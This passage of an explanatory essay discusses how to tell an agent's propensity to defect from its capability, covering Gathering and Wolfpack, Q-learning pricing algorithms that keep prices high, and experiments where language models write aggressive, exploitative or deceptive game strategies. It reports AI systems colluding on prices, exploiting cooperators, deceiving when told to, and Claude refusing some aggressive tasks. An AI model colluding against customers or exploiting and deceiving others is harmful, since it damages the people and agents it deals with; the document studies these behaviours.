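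A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why both settings matter. Suppose apples are so scarce that two players split a fixed supply equally, while a player on its own gets all of it. Hunting the rival takes 10 steps, during which the hunter collects nothing, and a successful hunt removes the rival for 25 steps. The hunter therefore gives up its half of the supply for 10 steps and, if it succeeds, gains the rival's half for 25. With a success rate of e, hunting gains more apples than it loses, on average, when 25e > 10, or e > 0.4. If tagged players stay out for 50 steps, the threshold falls to 0.2. But if apples grow back faster than one player can pick them, a player gains nothing by removing its rival, however accurate its aim.

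When the estimated payoffs made Gathering a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. The greed comes from the chance to collect all the apples. The fear comes from the fact that an agent that never fires at an aggressive rival gets no time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents tend to tag each other in turn, so each gets some.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, the two players are wolves chasing prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, called the capture radius, gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The idea is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, but two wolves can fend them off.

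The measure of defection is two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. A pair that always hunts together scores 0, and a pair that always hunts alone scores 1. A wolf that hunts alone doesn't attack its partner, so this kind of defection involves no aggression.

The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the capture radius was wider. Some learned to meet up first and then go after the prey, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for their partner. Depending on the settings, the empirical payoff matrix could be a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Chicken or a Stag Hunt.

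### Changing the agents and keeping the games

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues varied three features of the agents themselves. The effects on defection were as follows.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

An agent with a higher discount factor gives more weight to later rewards. Leibo and colleagues explain the result in Gathering by noting that tagging a rival brings no immediate benefit, only a better chance to collect apples afterwards. In the invented hunt above, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the success rate needed to make hunting worthwhile from 40 per cent to about 48. At 0.9, the extra apples come too late for hunting to be worthwhile, even if it never fails. When apples were very abundant, even the agents with the higher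 discount factor did not learn to attack.

An agent learns from a store of experience, which holds its recent moves and rewards. Leibo and colleagues compared stores of 100,000 and 1 million entries. A larger store gives an agent more experience of the other player's behaviour. They argue that in Gathering this improves dodging more than aiming, so attacks become less worthwhile. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

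Network size was the only change that had opposite effects in the two games. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to implementation complexity, meaning how hard a strategy is to learn and carry out, regardless of how much reward it earns. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but it has to track and target the rival to shoot it. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, but a pack hunter has to base its movements on where the partner is. In both games, the larger network helps with the strategy that depends on the other player, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

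Such networks were plausibly short of capacity. An agent's view covered 16 by 21 squares in three colour channels, or 1,008 numbers, which the first layer of the default network condensed into 32. If each unit is connected to every unit in the previous layer, the whole network has about 34,000 adjustable weights. The Llama model mentioned earlier has about two million times as many.

A matrix game would not show any of this. Both games can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both options are equally easy to pick, so there would be no reason to expect network size to matter more for defecting than for cooperating.

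### How far the explanation goes

Agents with larger networks used the beam more in Gathering but made fewer lone captures in Wolfpack, which is good evidence against a general tendency to defect more with size. It is weaker evidence against a tendency towards aggression in particular, because a wolf has nothing to gain by attacking its partner. The rewards are stronger evidence against that tendency, because both sizes of network learned from the same points for apples and the agents got no reward for harming anyone.

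Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by beam use, which counts every shot. Better aim doesn't raise this count directly and might even lower it, since an accurate agent needs fewer shots to remove a rival. The agents with larger networks therefore chose to fire more often. If the explanation is right, their propensity to attack rose because their greater capability made firing worth learning. Some shots were random, though. One move in ten was still chosen at random from eight actions, so even an agent with an entirely peaceful policy would have fired on slightly more than 1 per cent of steps.

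The Wolfpack measure is harder to interpret because it counts outcomes. A lone capture can happen because a wolf rushed ahead of its partner or because the partner got lost on the way. Some of the "defection" by small networks may therefore have been failed cooperation. If so, the larger networks were better at meeting up but no less inclined to hunt alone.

Greater general competence doesn't predict aggression, even within Gathering. A larger store of experience and a larger network should each help an agent learn, but the larger store reduced beam use and the larger network increased it. The outcome seems to depend on whether aiming or dodging improves more. The discount factor, which sets the agent's patience, is part of what the agent learns to maximise, so raising it changes the assigned objective, unlike enlarging the network.

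Leibo and colleagues proposed implementation complexity to interpret results they already had. They compared only two network sizes, so the results can't show whether aggression rises steadily with size, jumps once a network can aim, or levels off. Larger networks might also be more aggressive because they are better at something other than aiming. For example, the benefit of tagging a rival comes some time after the shot, and a small network may fail to connect the two, which would be a gap in comprehension. Leibo and colleagues did not test a version of the game with easier aiming, which would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

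### Firms that keep prices high

Research on pricing algorithms has the same problem in reverse. The algorithms cooperate with one another, and economists disagree about whether they learned to cooperate or only failed to learn to defect.

Two firms that sell similar products earn the most together by charging what a monopolist would, but each can then gain customers by charging slightly less. Here, cooperation means keeping prices high and defection means undercutting the other firm, although customers benefit from defection. In a single round, the firms settle at the Nash price, a lower price at which neither can earn more by changing its own price alone.

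Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated such a market. Each firm's algorithm used Q-learning, the same basic method as the agents in Gathering, but kept its estimates in a table instead of a network. It could charge any of 15 prices and took into account only the two firms' prices from the previous period. Its table therefore held 3,375 estimates, one for each of the 15 choices in each of 225 possible situations. The algorithms began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. A session ended once neither algorithm's policy had changed for 100,000 periods, and each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions.

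They measured cooperation by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit)/(monopoly profit − Nash profit),

which is 0 for competition and 1 for perfect collusion. Across a wide range of learning settings, Δ came out between 70 and 90 per cent. The algorithms had no instructions to collude and no means of communicating.

Economists don't count high prices alone as collusion. They look for a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting a bad idea, and Calvano and colleagues tested for one in three ways:

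- They took away the conditions that collusion needs. An algorithm without memory can't retaliate, and one that hardly values future profits has no reason to fear retaliation. In their main experiment, Δ was 85 per cent with patient algorithms. It fell to 16 per cent when the discount factor was 0.35, and was also small without memory. The coarse grid of prices could account for about 12 points of that.
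- They checked whether each algorithm's policy was a best response to its rival's. In about half the sessions of the main experiment it was for both, at least in the situations that actually arose, and the average loss from imperfect choices was 0.2 per cent.
- They forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

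Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish defectors and described them as having a "stubborn propensity to collude". On that account, the algorithms keep prices high because they have learned that rivals would punish undercutting.

### Failing to learn to undercut

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2020; journal version 2023), Abada and Lambin proposed a different cause. They simulated a few firms that each operated a fleet of household batteries, buying and storing electricity to sell later. The firms' Q-learning algorithms had access only to past market prices and their own payoffs. The algorithms soon reached outcomes that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin argued that imperfect exploration could explain this without any sophisticated strategy. An algorithm that stops experimenting too early may never learn that undercutting rivals is profitable.

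For example, suppose two agents without memory play Affonso's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma many times. Each agent keeps one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. After every round, it updates the estimate for the option it chose, moving it 15 per cent of the way towards the points it received.

While both agents are still experimenting, a spell of mutual defection may leave each with an estimate of 1.2 for defecting. If their estimates for cooperating are then near 3, both will keep cooperating and earning 3. The estimate for defecting stays at 1.2, even though defecting would now earn 5, because the agents update only the option they take. One experimental defection would raise it only to 1.77, and it would take four, with the partner still cooperating, to raise it above 3. If the agents have almost stopped experimenting by then, they may never defect that many times. They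 can't be punishing each other, since they don't remember each other's moves.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that errors of this kind are correlated between the agents. Their estimates drift together, so the agents often cooperate or defect at the same time, in irregular cycles. The effect disappears if the designer builds in careful exploration.

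It also disappears when agents that ignore future profits can learn from choices they did not make. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, compared algorithms that learned only from the price they had charged with algorithms that also calculated what other prices would have earned. When neither kind gave any weight to future profits, the first could end up near the monopoly price, while the second priced competitively. This is close to a direct test of comprehension, because the algorithms had the same aim and the same prices available, and they defected once they had the information that defecting would be profitable.

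In *Collusion by mistake* (2024), Abada, Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov later varied exploration directly. They analysed a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma between Q-learners without memory. If the agents keep exploring at a constant rate for ever, they don't settle on cooperation, but if exploration fades too quickly, they may never learn to compete. The researchers also simulated a market where firms chose how much to produce, and set the final exploration rate at 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. More thorough exploration led to less cooperation.

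An early summary of the battery study, *Algorithms in Power Markets*, also reported that a regulated participant could make the market more competitive by trading while the algorithms were still learning. This fits the idea that the algorithms' experience during training weakens competition, but it doesn't rule out punishment as the cause, because the same intervention might stop algorithms from learning to retaliate.

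### Telling a threat from a missed opportunity

In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano and colleagues accepted that high prices can be either genuine collusion, supported by a punishment scheme, or spurious, with the algorithms merely missing a chance to earn more. They traced the spurious kind to exploration in which every estimate starts too high. The algorithm tries an option, earns less than estimated, and moves on to the next until the estimates fall to realistic levels. Algorithms without memory that explored this way settled on prices well above cost, whereas algorithms that experimented at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above the unit cost of 1.

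That test may have made undercutting unusually easy to discover. The two products were identical, so a firm that charged slightly less than its rival took the entire market. In the 2020 simulation the products differed, and a small price cut won only some of the rival's customers.

In *Less than meets the eye*, Lambin (2024) revisited the 2020 market and reported that algorithms without memory reach high prices there too, which directly contradicts the original control. Lambin's explanation is that each algorithm first values its options while its rival is also experimenting. The algorithms are slow to correct these valuations, which can be badly wrong once both have settled down. The disagreement matters because the control without memory was some of the best evidence that the algorithms could find the benefit of undercutting when no punishment deterred them.

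Lambin and Epivent (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars, even though a firm that charges more is hardly cheating its rival. Calvano and colleagues replied that some recognised punishment strategies react to any departure from the agreed price, upwards or downwards. But they admitted they were puzzled that algorithms would learn this by trial and error.

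The most thorough re-examination is *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the 2020 market, stopped all learning, and tested the finished policies, which showed the original pattern. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier level in 98 per cent of pairs. But in 89 per cent of pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices from all 225 possible situations, so they will return to those prices after any disturbance, whether or not it was a defection.

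Calvano and colleagues had seen nearly the same thing in 2020, when 92 per cent of their sessions returned to the long-run prices from any starting point. They took this as evidence that the algorithms restart cooperation after punishing a defector, but it fits both interpretations. They also found that after a small forced price cut, both algorithms went even lower before recovering, which they thought a system just drifting back to its resting point would not do. It might, though, if the path back runs through a table whose entries have little relation to one another.

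Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then paired the agents with new partners. On their index of prices, where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price, the original pairs averaged 0.67, while pairs of agents from separate training runs averaged 0.13. They also had each agent face a scripted rival that kept its price high until the agent undercut it, and then charged the Nash price forever. More than three-quarters of the agents undercut this rival within four periods and so lost the chance to cooperate. An agent that had learned a general strategy of cooperating and punishing should have done much better, so these agents seem to have learned the habits of one partner.

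The best way to test whether undercutting would be profitable is to calculate the profit. Like Calvano and colleagues, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a single price cut usually lost money, as it did in 92 per cent of their pairs. But an agent doesn't have to return to its old prices after one period, so they used full knowledge of the rival's policy to calculate the agent's best possible plan. That plan would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 agents had nothing to gain. In five pairs that they trained under the original stopping rule, the average gain was smaller, at 10.4 per cent.

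This seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that half the sessions were in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier check considered only a single price change, after which the agent returned to its learned policy. The 2020 paper describes solving a system of linear equations, which fits that reading because a search over all possible plans would not be linear.

The tests largely undermine the claim that these policies enforce high prices against a competent rival. The policies do deter the crudest kind of undercutting, which could matter while an algorithm is still learning, because its isolated experiments with lower prices will mostly turn out badly. The profitable plans may need several well-chosen cuts in a row, and an algorithm that experiments at random, and less and less often, is unlikely to find one. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion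 from theory, with a model in which firms stop at a high price because they never learn how profitable undercutting is.

So the high prices are poor evidence that the algorithms have a low propensity to defect. Defecting takes no skill here, since an algorithm only has to set a lower price, but one with a wrong estimate of what undercutting would earn may not recognize that it is profitable.

### Capacity and experience

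Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also checked whether the agents' tables were too small to hold a punishment strategy. They wrote two such strategies by hand and stored each in a table of the same size. One responded to each period of undercutting with one period of low prices and then stopped punishing, while the other never stopped. Both worked as intended, so the tables were large enough to hold a proper punishment strategy, but training had not produced one.

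The agents here had enough capacity but lacked the right experience. Leibo and colleagues proposed a different limit for Gathering, where a small network may have been unable to represent good aim however long it was trained.

More capacity can even make the lack of experience worse. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200, each table grew from 3,375 entries to 8 million, but training stayed at 2 million steps. Most entries therefore could never be updated. The price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, so the agents with the larger tables competed much more. This doesn't show that they had become better at spotting a chance to undercut.

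Learning time is also a practical limit. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the algorithms needed 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. *Artificial Collusion*, another study of Q-learning, argues that the method can learn collusive equilibria only over periods too long to be relevant to a firm's objective.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents using more advanced learning methods collude more or less than Q-learning agents. Abada and colleagues replaced Q-learning with several alternatives, including an actor-critic method, which uses one neural network to choose actions and another to evaluate them, each with a hidden layer of 256 units. The apparent collusion disappeared, and the actor-critic algorithm consistently earned more than Q-learning. But Calvano and colleagues cite a study by Frick in which actor-critic algorithms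 learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning did. Actor-critic methods also differ from Q-learning in how they explore and what they estimate, so neither result isolates the effect of network size.

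## Measuring capability by telling agents to defect

An experimenter can ask a language model to think of a good way to undercut its rival. A pricing algorithm can't take that kind of request, though the experimenter can force it to cut its price. In a test of instructed defection, the experimenter tells each language model to be aggressive or selfish and measures how well it does.

The instruction is meant to bring the choice factor close to one for every model, so that any remaining difference in success comes from comprehension and skill. Suppose two models are told to be aggressive and play the same opponents, and one averages 2.3 points a round while the other averages 1.4. The model that averages 2.3 is better at aggression, even if it would never attack without being told to. This reasoning holds only if both models obey the instruction equally and the game rewards skilled aggression.

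A score for aggression is more useful alongside a score for cooperation, because many social skills serve both. An agent that can predict its partner's next move can use this to sustain cooperation or to pick the best moment to cheat. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) call skills that serve both purposes "differential capabilities". Such skills may help aggression and cooperation unequally, so a model that improves at both may improve faster at one.

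### Strategies written in advance

Willis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They asked the models for complete strategies instead of single moves, partly because earlier research had found that models choosing move by move miss simple patterns, such as an opponent that copies their moves.

1. The model received the rules and an instruction to write a strategy, in words, with one of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative or neutral. It wrote 25 for each attitude.
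2. GPT-4o turned all the descriptions into Python programs, including Claude's, so that differences in coding ability would not affect the comparison. The researchers fixed bugs by hand where the intention was clear and replaced the strategy where it wasn't.
3. Each of a model's 75 programs played each of the others in a match of 1,000 rounds. In some tournaments there was also noise, meaning a 10 per cent chance that any given move would flip to its opposite.

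They did this with three styles of prompt. The default prompt described the game directly. With the self-critique prompt, the model then listed faults in its strategy and rewrote it. The prose prompt described a situation such as a trade negotiation, without any game theory, and the model later adapted its plan to the game.

The programs mostly matched their labels. With the default prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26 to 30 per cent of rounds, depending on the opponent, and Claude's in 15 to 21 per cent. The cooperative strategies almost always cooperated with one another. Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies resembled tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

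GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 points a round against one another, the highest score both players can get at once. Its aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 against those same cooperative opponents and 1.81 against one another. Claude's aggressive strategies did worse, averaging between 1.42 and 1.56. Willis and colleagues also ran a separate tournament 200 times against 11 standard strategies written by people. The cooperative and neutral strategies of both models did well, and the aggressive ones did badly. They concluded that the models were better at writing cooperative strategies, but acknowledged that aggression might do better against other opponents.

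Self-critique narrowed the gap by raising the scores of GPT-4o's aggressive strategies to between 2.20 and 2.63 points, while the scores of its cooperative strategies barely fell. Willis and colleagues regard this as potentially dangerous, since users have more reason to choose aggression if they give up less by doing so.

The noisy matches exposed a weakness in cooperation. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, its partner copies the defection, the first player copies that, and they keep punishing each other until another accident interrupts them. At this level of noise, such a pair averages 2.25 points, the same as two players who choose at random. Under the default prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62 points against one another, and Claude's averaged only 2.07. Claude had written these strategies under an instruction to cooperate, so their many rounds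 of mutual defection show a lack of skill at cooperating rather than an inclination to defect.

### How successful strategies spread

If people copy whatever works for others, the payoffs also determine which attitudes become common. Willis and colleagues modelled this with a Moran process, a model from genetics. They started with 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. Every player played a match against every other, using a program drawn at random from the 25 for its attitude. The simulation then picked one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. The process repeated until all 12 players had the same attitude.

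If attitude made no difference to payoffs, each attitude would take over in a share of runs equal to its initial share of the population. With four players of each kind, aggression should therefore take over in a third of runs. With the default prompt and no noise, it took over in 14 per cent of runs for GPT-4o and 4 per cent for Claude. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, it took over in 66 per cent of runs for GPT-4o, almost exactly the 67 per cent expected by chance, and 36 per cent for Claude.

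The average payoffs explain the GPT-4o result. In the population that starts with eight aggressive players, each of them meets seven other aggressive players, two cooperative ones and two neutral ones. Adding up its average payoffs per round gives

7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.37.

A cooperative player meets eight aggressive players, one cooperative one and two neutral ones, which gives

8 × 1.55 + 1 × 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.38.

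Neither attitude has an advantage, so the outcome depends on chance. If even more players started out aggressive, aggression would have the advantage, because GPT-4o's aggressive strategies do better against aggression than its cooperative ones do. For Claude, the corresponding figures are 16.64 and 20.23, so a cooperative minority can usually recover.

Noise generally helped aggression. With self-critique and a balanced start, noise raised aggressive takeovers from 16 to 37 per cent for Claude and from 19 to 28 per cent for GPT-4o. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise prevents a victim from telling a deliberate defection from an accident, so the victim may hesitate to retaliate.

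Each player in a Moran process keeps the same strategy. Defection becomes more common because copies of aggressive players replace other players, and how often this happens depends on how well the aggressive players score. A more skilled model could therefore make a population more aggressive without being more inclined to defect.

### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One hypothesis, set out before the analysis, was that better reasoning would produce more effective aggressive strategies and so shrink the advantage of cooperation.

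To measure that advantage, Zúñiga Bolívar introduced an index of differential capabilities. It is the average payoff of a model's aggressive strategies against the three attitudes, divided by the average payoff of its cooperative strategies against the same three. An index of 1 means that aggression and cooperation earn equally well, and a lower index means that cooperation earns more. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt,

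(1.000 + 1.893 + 1.861)/(1.890 + 2.982 + 2.988) = 0.605.

After self-critique, the index rose to 0.913. Applying the same formula to the payoffs Willis and colleagues published for the two older models gives the following comparison.

| Model | Default | Prose | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.817 | 0.807 | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.454 | 0.825 | 0.577 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.599 | 0.830 | 0.798 |
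| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.605 | 0.673 | 0.913 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.514 | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.809 | 0.789 | 0.925 |

The newer models range from 0.454 to 0.925. Self-critique raised the index above its default value in all four, which Zúñiga Bolívar counts as partial support for the hypothesis. There was no systematic narrowing under the default and prose prompts.

The comparison between generations supports the hypothesis less well. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the index rose clearly with self-critique, fell clearly with the prose prompt and barely moved with the default. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Mini, it fell sharply with two of the prompts and hardly changed with the third. But GPT-5.4 Mini belongs to a smaller product tier, so it isn't a straightforward successor to GPT-4o. The coding step also differed, because each company's own model turned its strategies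 into programs. A low index might therefore partly reflect bad code.

In the Moran process, aggression still did poorly when the starting population was balanced and there was no noise. Cooperative takeovers were the most common result in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral takeovers were the most common in the other two. Which company made a model predicted the results better than the model's generation did, but Zúñiga Bolívar warns against treating this as cause and effect. Google's two models differed greatly from each other.

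### What a high index can hide

A model can raise its index by getting better at aggression or by writing "aggressive" strategies that aren't very aggressive. If its "aggressive" strategies cooperated with everyone as reliably as its cooperative ones did, the index would be 1.

A low index may come from perfect obedience, because constant defection scores poorly against opponents that retaliate. Suppose a model's aggressive strategies always defect and its cooperative and neutral strategies all play tit-for-tat. Over 1,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, an aggressive strategy scores 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 999, for an average of 1.004. The index is then about 0.43, close to GPT-5.4 Mini's 0.454. With the default prompt, that model's aggressive strategies did as they were told, cooperating in no more than 2.5 per cent of rounds against any kind of opponent.

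The payoffs also measure successful exploitation more directly. In any round, the two players' payoffs differ only when one defects and the other cooperates, and then by 5. Dividing the average gap between the two sides' payoffs by 5 therefore gives the share of rounds in which the aggressor exploited its opponent, minus the share in which the opponent exploited the aggressor. The table gives this net figure per 1,000 rounds against the same model's cooperative strategies. The cooperation rates are for the default prompt, averaged over the three kinds of opponent.

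| Model | Cooperation by aggressive strategies | Net exploitation, default | Net exploitation, self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 108 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 1 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 2 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 1 | 164 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 1 | 29 |

With the default prompt, the four newer models got about one free defection per match, which is what any strategy gets by defecting first against tit-for-tat. But their index values range from 0.454 to 0.809 and rank the models in the same order as the cooperation rates of their "aggressive" strategies. So for these models, the index mostly reflects how much those strategies cooperated. Only GPT-4o's strategies exploited cooperative opponents to any real extent.

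Self-critique then affected the models quite differently. GPT-4o's index rose from 0.817 to 0.870 while its net exploitation fell from 108 rounds to 8. This fits Willis and colleagues' explanation that its aggressive strategies earned more because they cooperated more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 softened in a similar way, with the gap in cooperation rate between its cooperative and aggressive strategies shrinking from 56 percentage points to 16. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the best candidate for a real gain in aggressive skill, since its net exploitation rose from 1 round to 164 and its aggressive strategies still cooperated far less than its cooperative ones.

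This also affects how worrying an aggressive takeover is. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, self-critique raised the share of aggressive takeovers for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 to 59 per cent. But the strategies labelled aggressive were much milder with self-critique. Players in the resulting populations would earn 2.43 points a round from one another, compared with 1.00 for the aggressive strategies that Claude wrote without self-critique.

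Net exploitation has its own weakness, because each model's aggressive strategies played against that model's cooperative ones. A model will look like a better exploiter if its cooperative strategies are easy to exploit. Cooperative strategies that score poorly against one another can also raise the index by lowering its denominator. With the prose prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies averaged only 2.57 points against one another, compared with 3.00 under the default prompt, and this accounts for part of its high index of 0.822. A fair comparison would require all the models to face the same opponents.

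### When a model refuses or softens the order

Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated in 41 per cent of rounds against one another and 63 per cent against cooperative strategies. These rates alone don't show whether the model was reluctant to write anything harsher, or whether it took "aggressive" to mean "out for itself" and recognised that constant defection earns little in a repeated game. The strategies did earn 1.99 points a round against one another, about twice what Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned from mutual defection.

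Outright refusal is easier to spot. Willis and colleagues originally included a prose scenario in which academic researchers could share findings with a colleague or hide them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. The refusals stopped when they changed the setting to commercial engineering. That change can hardly have affected Claude's ability to plan a betrayal, so anyone who scored the refusals as failures would have mistaken reluctance for inability.

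A model could even cooperate more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. In that case, its score under the selfish instruction would provide almost no evidence about its skill at defecting.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) checked comprehension and obedience more fully in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs for games in which each program can read its opponent's code. To test whether models understood such code, they first showed them 239 human-written strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. Kimi K2 answered correctly 87 per cent of the time when it reasoned step by step, and 83 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text.

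They then instructed some agents to use deception wherever it helped. These agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, so they were clearly trying. Yet they did not do substantially better than their opponents in either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid. Poor comprehension and disobedience are unlikely explanations. The agents may have lacked skill at deception, or the games may have left little room for it, since each agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing its next one.

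### Large groups

Tit-for-tat works because a player can punish the one opponent that cheated. In a large group, withdrawing cooperation also hurts those who cooperated, so aggression might work better. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same method of written strategies to groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the February 2026 version, six models each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "exploitative" strategies for each of three 20-round games.

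- In a public goods game, contributions doubled before the group shared them out. Contributing costs a player 1 point and brings back 2 points divided by the size of the group. The net cost is therefore 0.5 points in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64.
- In a collective risk game, everyone received 2 points if at least half the group contributed. A player that kept its contribution got 1 point more, whether or not the group reached the threshold.
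- In a common resource game, players harvested from a stock that regrows, like fish in a lake. If everyone showed restraint, the stock recovered fully and each player earned 2 points every round, or 40 in total. If everyone harvested heavily in the first round, each got 4 points and the stock was gone for good.

When all the players in a public goods game used Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies, they defected all the time and earned the minimum possible. DeepSeek R1's exploitative strategies did well together because they cooperated. Results generally got worse as groups grew, most of all for GPT-5 Mini in the collective risk game. Some of its strategies relied on a rota for taking turns to contribute, although the prompt had ruled out prearranged schedules. They punished other players for not following the rota, so much of the resulting defection came from a misunderstanding.

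Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who copied the models and attitudes that earned the most. In the public goods game, Claude's exploitative strategies became the most common in all 100 runs, both with groups of four and with groups of 64. In the common resource game, collective strategies won every run with groups of four, but exploitative ones won every run with groups of 64. At the end, the larger groups were getting 5 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 73 per cent in the smaller ones.

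Claude's exploitative strategies for this game earned the least possible when they played among themselves, but beat all other strategies in mixed groups. They were also simple and closely resembled one another, defecting consistently, while Claude's collective strategies were much more varied. Exploiting others successfully in a large anonymous group may take little more than a willingness to free-ride, whereas the same behaviour earns about 1 point a round in a two-player repeated game.

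### Whether newer models made outcomes worse

The abstract of the February version stated that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for society than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The current version tests only Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and no longer makes this claim.

Even as first stated, the claim was about agents that had been told to exploit others, so it concerned capability more than propensity. Some of the models that did better under that instruction hardly responded to it. In the common resource game, for example, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B kept the group's earnings higher than Claude, Gemini and GPT did when most players had exploitative instructions. But Mistral wrote nearly the same strategies whichever attitude it was prompted to take. The centres of its two sets of strategies were only about 0.1 standard deviations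 apart in all three games, while Claude's were 1.4 apart in the public goods game and 1.6 in the collective risk game.

Mistral and Llama also failed to turn some of their descriptions into working programs. Willis and colleagues kept only the programs that worked, which they acknowledge probably favoured simpler strategies. The older models may have been less harmful because they were worse at carrying out a harmful instruction. DeepSeek R1 doesn't fit this pattern, because it reasons before answering but its exploitative strategies were also fairly cooperative.

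The wording of the instruction also mattered. The February version used one word for each attitude and left the models to interpret it. In the current version, Willis and colleagues used four words for each, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for one attitude and "selfish" and "opportunistic" for the other. Nearly all of these words produced strategies closer to those of their own group than to those of the other. The exception was "collective" itself, which led all three models to produce strategies closer to the selfish ones in the common resource game.

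Because the strategies are programs, researchers can also check what the models understood. A typical selfish strategy from GPT-5.4 Mini for the public goods game defects in the first and last rounds. In between, it cooperates only after at least half of its opponents have cooperated for two rounds in a row, and it defects permanently after two consecutive rounds below that level. The strategy clearly accounts for the final round and the value of other players' cooperation. But a group made up entirely of this strategy would be locked into defection after two rounds, because no copy cooperates until others have.

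### A ceiling for skilled aggression

An aggressive strategy might earn little because it is bad or because no strategy could have earned much in that game. To tell which, an experimenter needs to know the most that any strategy could have earned. The experimenter can calculate this maximum against a fixed opponent, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for pricing algorithms.

Against tit-for-tat, the best plan is to cooperate for 999 rounds and defect in the last, which averages 3.002 points per round, compared with 3 for cooperating throughout. Since even a perfect exploiter would gain only 0.002 points per round over a cooperator, matches against tit-for-tat can't measure skill at exploitation. They mainly show whether an agent can recognize when trying to exploit its opponent would lower its own score.

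Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, is a much better opponent for this purpose. Against it, an agent that always defects averages about 1.01 points and one that always cooperates averages 3. An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating never provokes retaliation, so it gets 5 and 3 points in turn and averages 4. An agent that finds this pattern has noticed how much defection its opponent tolerates and exploited it, and it scores higher than an indiscriminately aggressive agent could.

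*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* already provides a large panel of opponents. Its tournament ran language-model agents against 240 classical strategies, and the agents matched, and sometimes beat, the best of them. An overall ranking still rewards cooperation wherever opponents retaliate, so experimenters would need to score aggression separately against the opponents that a clever strategy can exploit. A model told to exploit tit-for-two-tats has the skill if it averages 3.9 points. If it averages 3, it may have failed to see how or declined to do it, and the experimenter would have to read its strategy or quiz it about the opponent to tell which.

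## Measuring propensity with easy choices and with pressure

A test of propensity takes the opposite approach to instructed defection. The experimenter makes defecting and cooperating easy enough that every model tested could do either, then lets each model choose.

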